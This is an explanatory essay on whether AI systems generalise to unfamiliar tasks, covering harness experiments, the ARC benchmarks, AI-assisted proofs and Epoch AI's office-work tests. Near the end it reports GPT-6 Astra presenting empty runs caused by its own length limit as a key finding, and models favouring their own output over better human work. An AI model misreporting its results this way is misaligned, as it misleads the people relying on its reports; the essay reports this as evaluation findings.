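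Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks and tested it on longer ones. They also kept some subjects out of the training data. The table gives the model's scores out of 100 before and after training, both with the harness and on its own.

| Task | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Model alone | Recursive harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
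| Find a passage in a conversation | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 0 → 1 | 2 → 88 |
| Follow links in a network | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 8 → 8 | 30 → 98 |
| Label questions and count them | 32,000 | 256,000 | 32 → 32 | 32 → 60 |
| Label records and list matching pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 24 → 28 | 18 → 75 |
| Label and count spam messages | none | 132,000 | 32 → 36 | 36 → 56 |

The first two rows exaggerate the difference, because the test inputs were mostly longer than the model was built to read at once. The pairs task is a fairer comparison, since its input fits easily. But the model working alone was told to answer directly, so the study doesn't show how well it would do with a long chain of thought.

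Results from other harnesses help show what made the difference. One harness could run code but not call other copies. Its score rose from 14 to 84 on following links, which a program can do by itself, but fell from 14 to 0 on counting questions, because labelling a question requires understanding it. A more conventional coding harness could call helpers but scored only 1 on the pairs task after training. Its model had learned habits, such as writing out long lists by hand, that work only when the input is short.

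The training carried over less well to tasks that need to be divided differently. On eight harder tests, a stronger model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, averaged 46.1 in the recursive harness. Training on the short tasks raised this only to 48.5. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each test, find a program that could solve them, and invent practice tasks that the same program would solve. Training on solutions to these tasks raised the average to 58.5. The model could apply a way of dividing tasks that it already knew to new material, but it mostly had to be taught each new way.

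A final experiment chained four tasks, with each correct answer unlocking the next. The trained model solved individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it would have finished about 90% of the chains if the tasks were no harder in sequence, but it finished only 55.2%. Further training taught it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after solving each one, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt without the further training lowered the figure from 55.2% to 47.2%.

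### Where does the combining happen?

When a model runs code in a harness, the program combines the pieces. The same Python loop can process ten pieces or ten thousand, and a variable can hold any result, even an unfamiliar one. Python, rather than the network, provides the structural systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. Inside the network, an intermediate result has to be in a form that later layers have learned to use.

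Willkomm and colleagues' network could nearly always do each step of a three-rule chain separately, but never the whole chain. A short program that passed the result of each step back to the network for the next would have raised the score from zero to about 99% without changing the network's weights. The network and program together could then have completed the chain, though the network alone still could not.

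A program only helps if it is the right one for the task, and in the MIT study the network chose it. With the harness, the network no longer has to generalise to an unfamiliar whole, but it does have to recognise how an unfamiliar task divides into familiar parts. This is often easier, because the same program can work for thousands of different inputs. It is harder when the parts affect each other, as phrases do in CFQ.

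### Who gets the credit?

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs explicit symbols. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he wrote that there was no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI. His main example was AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model suggests ideas and a separate program makes logical deductions about geometry. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argued that by giving their models tools such as Python, leading companies had accepted the idea without admitting it.

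While solving unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand that recorded the level, the positions of objects and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly built and used symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody outside the company knew how robust this ability was or how the system worked.

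The same facts also support the opposite reading. If nobody programmed the shorthand, a large network learned to invent and use symbols because doing so helped it score well, which is what believers in scale would expect. Richard Sutton has always objected specifically to knowledge that people build in by hand. He told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", but notes that a model devises for itself are symbolic without being manually crafted.

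The two sides can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it counts as "scale alone". In the strict sense, the term excludes any added symbolic parts, while in a looser sense, closer to Sutton's, it excludes only hand-built knowledge of the task.

| Feature | Who supplies it | Scale alone, strictly? | Scale alone, loosely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, or notes in the model's own shorthand | the trained network | yes | yes |
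| Python | engineers, as one tool for all tasks | no | yes |
| Examples of how to break up SCAN commands | researchers, for one test | no | no |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction program | engineers, for geometry | no | no |

On the strict meaning of "scale alone", Marcus is right that systems relying on Python are neurosymbolic, and their success is evidence that symbolic tools are useful, but not that networks need them. Astra's notes support him less, because on either meaning they count as scale alone if training produced them. The practice tasks in the MIT study are hard to classify even on the looser meaning, because another AI model worked out how to divide the tasks, but researchers had told it to study those particular tests.

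Marcus said in 2024 that language models should become components of larger systems, and this has largely happened. In the same essay he said that the current approach had reached a plateau, but the models of the next two years disproved this. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to the Scientific American article. But the MIT study used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach a network to write better symbolic programs.

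Someone who cares only about what AI systems can do has little reason to settle how much credit belongs to the network, the harness or the tools, since a company that uses an AI agent gets all three together. The company still needs to know which harness produced a score, because the same model can score very differently under another one. Marcus quotes results for Astra of 63% and 99% on the same puzzle games under two different harnesses. A new harness can take days to write, while training a model takes months, so abilities can improve suddenly between model releases, and a test of the model alone can miss the improvement.

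The division of labour also affects how far to trust a system on untested cases. If a program counts 10,000 labels, the count will be right however unusual the labels are. But the accuracy of the labels, and the choice to answer the question by counting them, still depend on how well the network generalises.

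## What do tests of learning unfamiliar tasks show?

A better harness can raise a model's score, and so can practising for the test. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make practice less useful. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program, or by supplying so much training data that nearly every new situation resembles an old one. With enough data, a program could play any video game by looking up the most similar situation in a table and repeating the response stored there.

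One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

### Chollet's formula in words

For a single task, Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns is roughly

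skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He averages this over a range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that people value.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Skill | how well the learner's finished method handles new situations in the task |
| Generalisation difficulty | the share of a good solution that is still missing if one has the simplest method that fits the training examples, plus everything the learner started with |
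| Priors | the share of a good solution that the learner contained before it met the task |
| Experience | the relevant information that training gave the learner and that was still new to it |

All of these quantities except skill are based on the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 characters long. If a learner's built-in routines leave 800 characters to write, its priors are 0.2. If adding the simplest method that fits the training examples leaves 600, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. A fast learner that needs 0.2 of experience scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 times its skill. A slow learner that needs the same information five times scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5 times its skill. A learner that starts with the whole solution scores zero, however well it performs, because it has nothing left to generalise.

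Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. ARC controls the terms only roughly. It limits experience by giving a few examples of each puzzle, and limits priors by building the puzzles from ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. It is useful here because it explains why two systems with the same score can differ in how much they had to generalise.

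### A puzzle with two transformations

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to find the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, getting every square right. The small puzzle below has the same format. Digits stand for colours, 0 is an empty square, and slashes separate the rows. The solver doesn't see the middle column.

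| | Before | Halfway | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 120 / 000 / 000 | 001 / 002 / 000 | 000 / 001 / 002 |
| Example 2 | 006 / 000 / 070 | 000 / 700 / 006 | 000 / 000 / 706 |
| Test | 304 / 000 / 500 | 503 / 000 / 004 | ? |

The rule is to rotate the grid a quarter-turn clockwise and then let every coloured square fall as far as it can. In the first example, the rotation moves 1 and 2 to the right-hand column, and both then fall one row. This example also fits a rule in which the whole pattern slides down together. The second example excludes that rule, because the 7 falls although the 6 is already at the bottom. The answer to the test is 000 / 003 / 504. A solver that applied the steps in the wrong order would get 530 / 000 / 400.

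If a solver knows how to turn a grid and how to make squares fall, doing both to a new grid is systematic generalisation. To solve the puzzle, it must also discover that these are the two steps it needs. Ten known transformations give 110 possible rules of one or two steps to check against the examples, while 100 transformations and up to four steps give about 101 million. A solver can therefore combine steps perfectly and still fail because it searches badly, which was also a problem with TranSGrid.

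Some puzzles also require concepts that a solver may lack. One of Chollet's combines extending a line, turning at obstacles and reaching a goal efficiently. A solver with no concept of an obstacle can't get one by recombining its other concepts, so it has to form one from three or four examples. Chollet's kind of adaptability therefore includes systematic generalisation, but also finding the right combination of concepts and learning new ones.

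### The first two versions

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out with the 2019 paper. It had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Chollet had three people with high IQs try the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. This shows the puzzles are solvable, but not how well an average person would do on them. He knew of no machine-learning method that could make real progress on them.

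The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has held yearly contests since 2024, originally to test whether AGI needs new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the first contest. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, at about $20 a puzzle, after training on some of the public puzzles. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which would cost about $3,400 a puzzle at the same rate.

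ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with more puzzles that combine several interacting rules. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The publicly released version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%. The table shows how scores rose after that.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
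| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | up to about $0.42 |

The 2025 contest figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and ARC Prize lists the scores of the two commercial models. The last cost is an upper limit, calculated from the contest's budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, which is listed in ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Contest entries also have to run without internet access, so they can't use the largest commercial models. The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters.

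Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 contest. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that his team was one of four to pass the contest's target of 85% on the private puzzles. The results were announced on 4 December, and this was the last contest to use ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. Players aren't told what the controls do or how to win, so they have to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

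The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so a player that wins only after a lot of trial and error does badly. This is closer to Chollet's measure than a count of puzzles solved would be, because the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. The baseline is demanding enough that OpenAI estimated the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

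The first results were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at other things.

Later that month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered a partial explanation. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its earlier moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

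OpenAI changed one setting to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from one action to the next, and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Before the changes, it had apparently used most of its reasoning to re-derive earlier conclusions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, which any customer can use, provided that companies report them along with the cost. He ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format.

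### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it selected. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. The games came from a set that is not public. The costs are for the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
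|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |

More reasoning per action lowered the total cost, because Astra then needed fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. By this measure, it learned the games from less experience than people did.

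In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. She also warns against the comparison many reports made between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

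Her headline is overstated, however. In the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models. Memory was necessary for the near-perfect score, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, reached only 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning in a similar way.

The adapter score seems fairer to compare with people's scores, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard score better measures how well a model chooses what to write down when it will keep only its notes. Both scores matter to someone building an agent that works for days, but only the adapter score mainly measures how well a model learns an unfamiliar game.

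Later models show the same gap. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. The ranking depends on the harness, so combining scores from both can't show which model learns best.

### Did the models learn to adapt?

The simplest reading of these results is that leading models can now do what Chollet's tests require. They learn the rules of a hidden game while playing it, without instructions and in few moves. Smaller systems can do much of this too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry to the 2026 contest that ran on a single graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-3. Each agent tested its guesses about a game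 with short runs of actions. It kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had rejected and the scripts it could reuse. The model's weights did not change in response to the test games, so everything it learned about them was held in its context and these files.

This is good evidence of the recombination that ARC requires, which means reusing known ideas in new arrangements. A system that only repeated memorised answers couldn't solve private puzzles that require exact answers, and one that used its memory more loosely would struggle to play hidden games in fewer moves than people.

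But some of this ability may come from practice on similar tasks. ARC's files represent colours as numbers. ARC Prize (2025) found that a model used the right colour names in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number meant which colour. Its training data evidently included ARC material, so the style of puzzle was familiar even though the private puzzles were new. One of the submissions that Frieder selected for each contest also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

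In Chollet's terms, that kind of practice adds to a model's priors. ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting the actions a player takes in a game, but it doesn't account for what the player already knew. If Astra had practised on thousands of games built from the same ideas, its efficiency under Chollet's full formula would be much lower than its action count suggests. People also start with a lifetime of experience, which for many includes video games. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and it is unclear whether a language model and a person could ever meet that condition.

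ARC Prize's table of scores offers a little evidence about how far practice carries over. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Doing well on the puzzles was therefore not enough to do well on the games. ARC Prize doesn't state the harness for each score, so part of the gap between the two models on the games may come from memory the harness provides rather than from the models.

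Small networks trained from scratch show more clearly what a learner can do with little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer only on ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but 7% in ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public ranking by late 2026. Vakde argues that, excluding large language models and systems that use large amounts of artificial training data, ARC is still unsolved as a test of how much a system can learn from little data.

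"Adaptation" and "practice" are largely compatible explanations. Lake and Baroni's network learned through practice to pick up new small languages, but mostly ones that followed familiar patterns. The equivalent question about Astra is whether it can learn only games that resemble those it has practised on.

In 2019, Chollet proposed testing a system on variants of a game it has trained on. Outsiders would write the variants so that the best strategy for the original no longer works, and the test would measure how much experience the system needs to master each one. Testing current models this way would require companies to disclose which games they used in training. OpenAI has pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But that game is a sequel, so writing about the original may have contained much of what the model needed.

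### Did the test measure what Chollet hoped?

Even if the models do adapt, ARC may have measured a narrower ability than Chollet expected. In 2019, Chollet suggested that people could teach a human-level ARC solver a wide range of human tasks by showing it a few examples. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that a chess program would reveal how people think. He also listed as a weakness of the test that no one had established a link between ARC scores and other abilities.

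The scores give some reason to doubt that a high result measures a general ability to learn new rules. o3 scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, but a released version then got about 3% on a harder set of puzzles in the same format. A general ability should have carried over better. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on simple games, partly because of how the harness handled its memory, after OpenAI had already credited it with solving a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

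Special-purpose solvers raise a related doubt. In 2025, the company Poetiq built a system that had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. The Decoder reports an observer's objection that the approach might not transfer to practical work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised, but the larger system behind it was not. Running a program against examples works well when the examples are enough to show whether the program is right, but many real tasks have no such check.

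The tests have also not revealed a single missing idea, though ARC Prize still held in 2025 that AGI needed new ideas. Frieder attributes top scores on ARC-AGI-2 and 3 to many complementary choices about design, training and the use of computing power, with no one component responsible. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough could answer that models that reason at length were the breakthrough, and ARC Prize itself ranked them with the invention of language models. But systems reached top scores on ARC-AGI-2 without the new kind of network that some critics of deep learning had thought necessary. As with other tests, it is disputed whether the programs these systems write make them symbolic.

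### Is it fair to move to a new test?

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas. People who think AGI has arrived may see this as raising the standard after it has been met.

Researchers had long complained that whenever a machine learned to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that people can only become good at chess by using a general ability to learn, but a machine can become good at it in other ways, so no single skill proves that a machine is intelligent. He made an exception for tasks that consist of acquiring new skills across a broad range, and ARC was his attempt at such a task. His argument therefore doesn't fully justify setting ARC aside now that machines have passed it.

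A better defence is that any one test can reveal a gap but can't prove that no gaps remain. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says its tests measure the remaining gap. On that view, once a test is solved, the next one should test for other gaps. The 2019 paper had already called the fixed puzzles too limited and suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and learn from feedback, so the move to interactive games wasn't an excuse invented after AI systems did well on the puzzles.

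Replacing a test is legitimate if the result of the old one still counts. People who took a score below 1% in spring as evidence that models couldn't adapt should take a score near 100% in autumn as evidence that they can, at least in small games. If they count every failure but attribute every success to a flaw in the test, no result can change their conclusion.

The human baseline will matter more for ARC-AGI-4 than it did for earlier versions. Chollet's 2019 list of weaknesses did not include invention, and many people rarely come up with an idea that is new to the world. If ordinary testers can solve the new tasks and machines can't, there is a real gap by ARC Prize's own definition. But a machine that fails tasks only exceptional people can solve could still be as general as most people.

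## Do results in mathematics and office work show that the gap has closed?

ARC keeps some of its puzzles private so that models can't have memorised the answers. Unsolved problems in mathematics offer similar protection, because no training data contains a proof that nobody has found. A new proof often combines known theorems in a new order, so finding one is evidence that a model can combine familiar parts in a new way. The model also has to use each theorem correctly, because a theorem applies only under certain conditions, and one step that doesn't meet them can invalidate everything after it.

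In 2026, AI models solved or helped to solve several famous problems. People contributed very little to the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and a great deal to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs. A spacing of a fifth of a unit gives about 6n, because most points are then one unit from 12 others, some of them diagonally, since 3² + 4² = 5². In Erdős's best grids, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero.

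OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements that do. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems. It describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and has no software for searching through proof strategies.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, confirms the model's proof and gives a shorter version. The model had produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people had then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. The mathematicians simplified the argument further, for example by using one prime number where the model had used many.

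The proof starts from Erdős's grid, where each point can be written as a number a + bi, with i the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 can give 4 + 7i or 8 − i, which are both √65 from the origin. Each further prime that splits like this doubles the number of choices, which gives more points at the same distance. Erdős used more primes in this one number system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more factors.

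Most of the parts already existed.

| Part of the proof | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| Treating grid points as numbers that factorise | Erdős's construction, seen in modern terms |
| A counting argument that yields many numbers of size exactly 1 | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for a different problem |
| An endless series of larger number systems that stay manageable | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 |
| Such a series in which chosen primes split completely | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021 |

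Mathematicians had already used such series to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. Applying them to points in a plane was new and not obvious. Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation, which uses one larger number system and more primes, only gives Erdős's result again. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample. He had thought of using growing number systems, but found the idea intimidating and made no progress.

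W. T. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Without hints, the expert could try every possible set, so a proof that needs k yes-or-no hints takes up to 2^k tries, which is 1,024 for ten hints and about a trillion for 40. For the unit distance problem, Gowers would start by telling the expert to look for a counterexample and then to generalise the best known construction. He guesses that the full list is short, and that a celebrated proof about a related problem would have needed a longer one.

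The model therefore handled an unfamiliar combination of advanced ideas correctly, but it may not have had to search far to find it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did on the model's proof. She also points out that one success doesn't show how often AI has produced a false proof.

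### A proof with a human guide

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude.

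Alpöge contributed much more than a question. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the Riemann hypothesis. Claude then developed much of the technical argument, including parts that drew on areas Alpöge had not mastered. The proof builds on a method that had settled a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hints, although nobody has worked out how many he gave or how much they narrowed the search. The account of who did what comes mainly from Alpöge.

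He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds.

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
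- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. He has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version still relied on thirteen intermediate statements that it did not prove. The proof is correct, but it is too early to say how much of it rearranges known ideas and how much is new in a deeper sense.

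### What a checker contributes

The main objection to treating these results as signs of general ability is that mathematics has unusually good checkers. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1% of attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which an automatic checker will pick out. Without a checker, the user has 500 documents, of which about five are right and many of the others may look just as convincing. Checkers also help in training, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score attempts.

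OpenAI released many more mathematical results on 6 October. Marcus (2026) responded in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complaining that the company had not disclosed the model's design, training or failure rate, or whether it had used Lean to filter the model's attempts. He wrote that the system might be a step towards AGI or merely a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever".

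Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but notes that it depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It also depended on Lean and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that many people had spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likens the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

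The comparison with Deep Blue is misleading in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while models like Claude also write software and draft business plans. But Marcus may still be right that a method which produces proofs won't produce good business plans, even if the same model is used for both.

The unit distance result is harder to explain by automatic checking, because the model wrote its proof in one attempt and people checked it by reading. There was still some selection, since OpenAI tried a collection of problems and announced a success without giving the overall success rate. The model may also have learned to reason partly by practising on problems with checkable answers. The proof would still be a new combination, but it would be unclear whether the ability carries over to work that is hard to score.

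OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields carries over from mathematics, and should be useful in biology, engineering and medicine too. This is plausible, but a mathematical proof doesn't test it. Progress has been uneven even between mathematics and software engineering, which both have good ways to check answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

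### Evidence from outside mathematics

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested the generality of Claude Fable 5.2 by giving it very different tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. By that definition, he calls Fable "almost" AGI and says its abilities are still uneven.

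In one test he asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console. As far as he knew, no public instructions existed. Fable learned how to use the lights, knob and joystick from the code of the keyboard's two control apps, then wrote six games that worked on the first try. This looks like a new combination of familiar skills, and unlike a proof, the result had to work on a physical device. However, a program that fails to run also gives clear feedback, so the objection about checkers still partly applies.

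Two other tasks had no such feedback. Mollick asked Fable to start a business, and it proposed a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of business students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business. He also asked it to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second childish. Fable identified neither problem until he complained.

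Mollick is one expert user reporting his impressions, and he did not compare Fable with people doing the same tasks. His impressions still suggest that Fable can combine skills well in work outside mathematics, though he describes a weakness in recognising whether the result is good.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that researchers have adequate ways to measure what AI systems can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators found that the horse was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements, and that it failed when the questioners didn't know the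 answers.

Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have picked up the proof from Alpöge in the way the horse picked up its answers. But Alpöge could still tell it which directions looked promising. Mitchell's view is also a reason to be cautious about inferring one ability from another. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly recognise an experiment that didn't run properly, because human abilities tend to occur together. A machine's abilities may be grouped differently, so researchers have to test each one.

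### Six models at the office

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

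In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task.

| Model | Round | Average score |
|---|---|---|
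| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so the 17-point gap between them suggests that those benchmarks don't measure something that matters at work. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

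An average score of 82% can still mean that no task was done well enough. If a task had ten requirements, and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Models may also be meeting the easier requirements, in which case less than 82% of the work is done. Hong and colleagues give the example of research planning, where models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

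However, the result of "none" depends partly on which tasks are in the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the models will always appear to fail every task that remains.

### Which faults are failures to combine?

In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In a pilot experiment from the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, and then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing. In the same round, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and produced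 a chart crammed with information.

Only some of these faults could be failures of systematic generalisation, and a follow-up test could often help to tell.

| Fault | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook cut-off answers for a finding | judgement, or failure to combine known facts | Ask whether the length limit could explain the empty answers |
| Crowded chart despite examples | judgement, or failure to learn a style from examples | State the style in words |
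| Reused existing ideas | lack of originality | Supply a new idea and ask for the experiment |
| Relied on first attempt | judgement about when to stop | Require several different attempts |
| Missed the main findings | judgement about what matters | List the findings and ask for a ranking |
| Preferred its own work | judgement of quality | Hide which work is whose |

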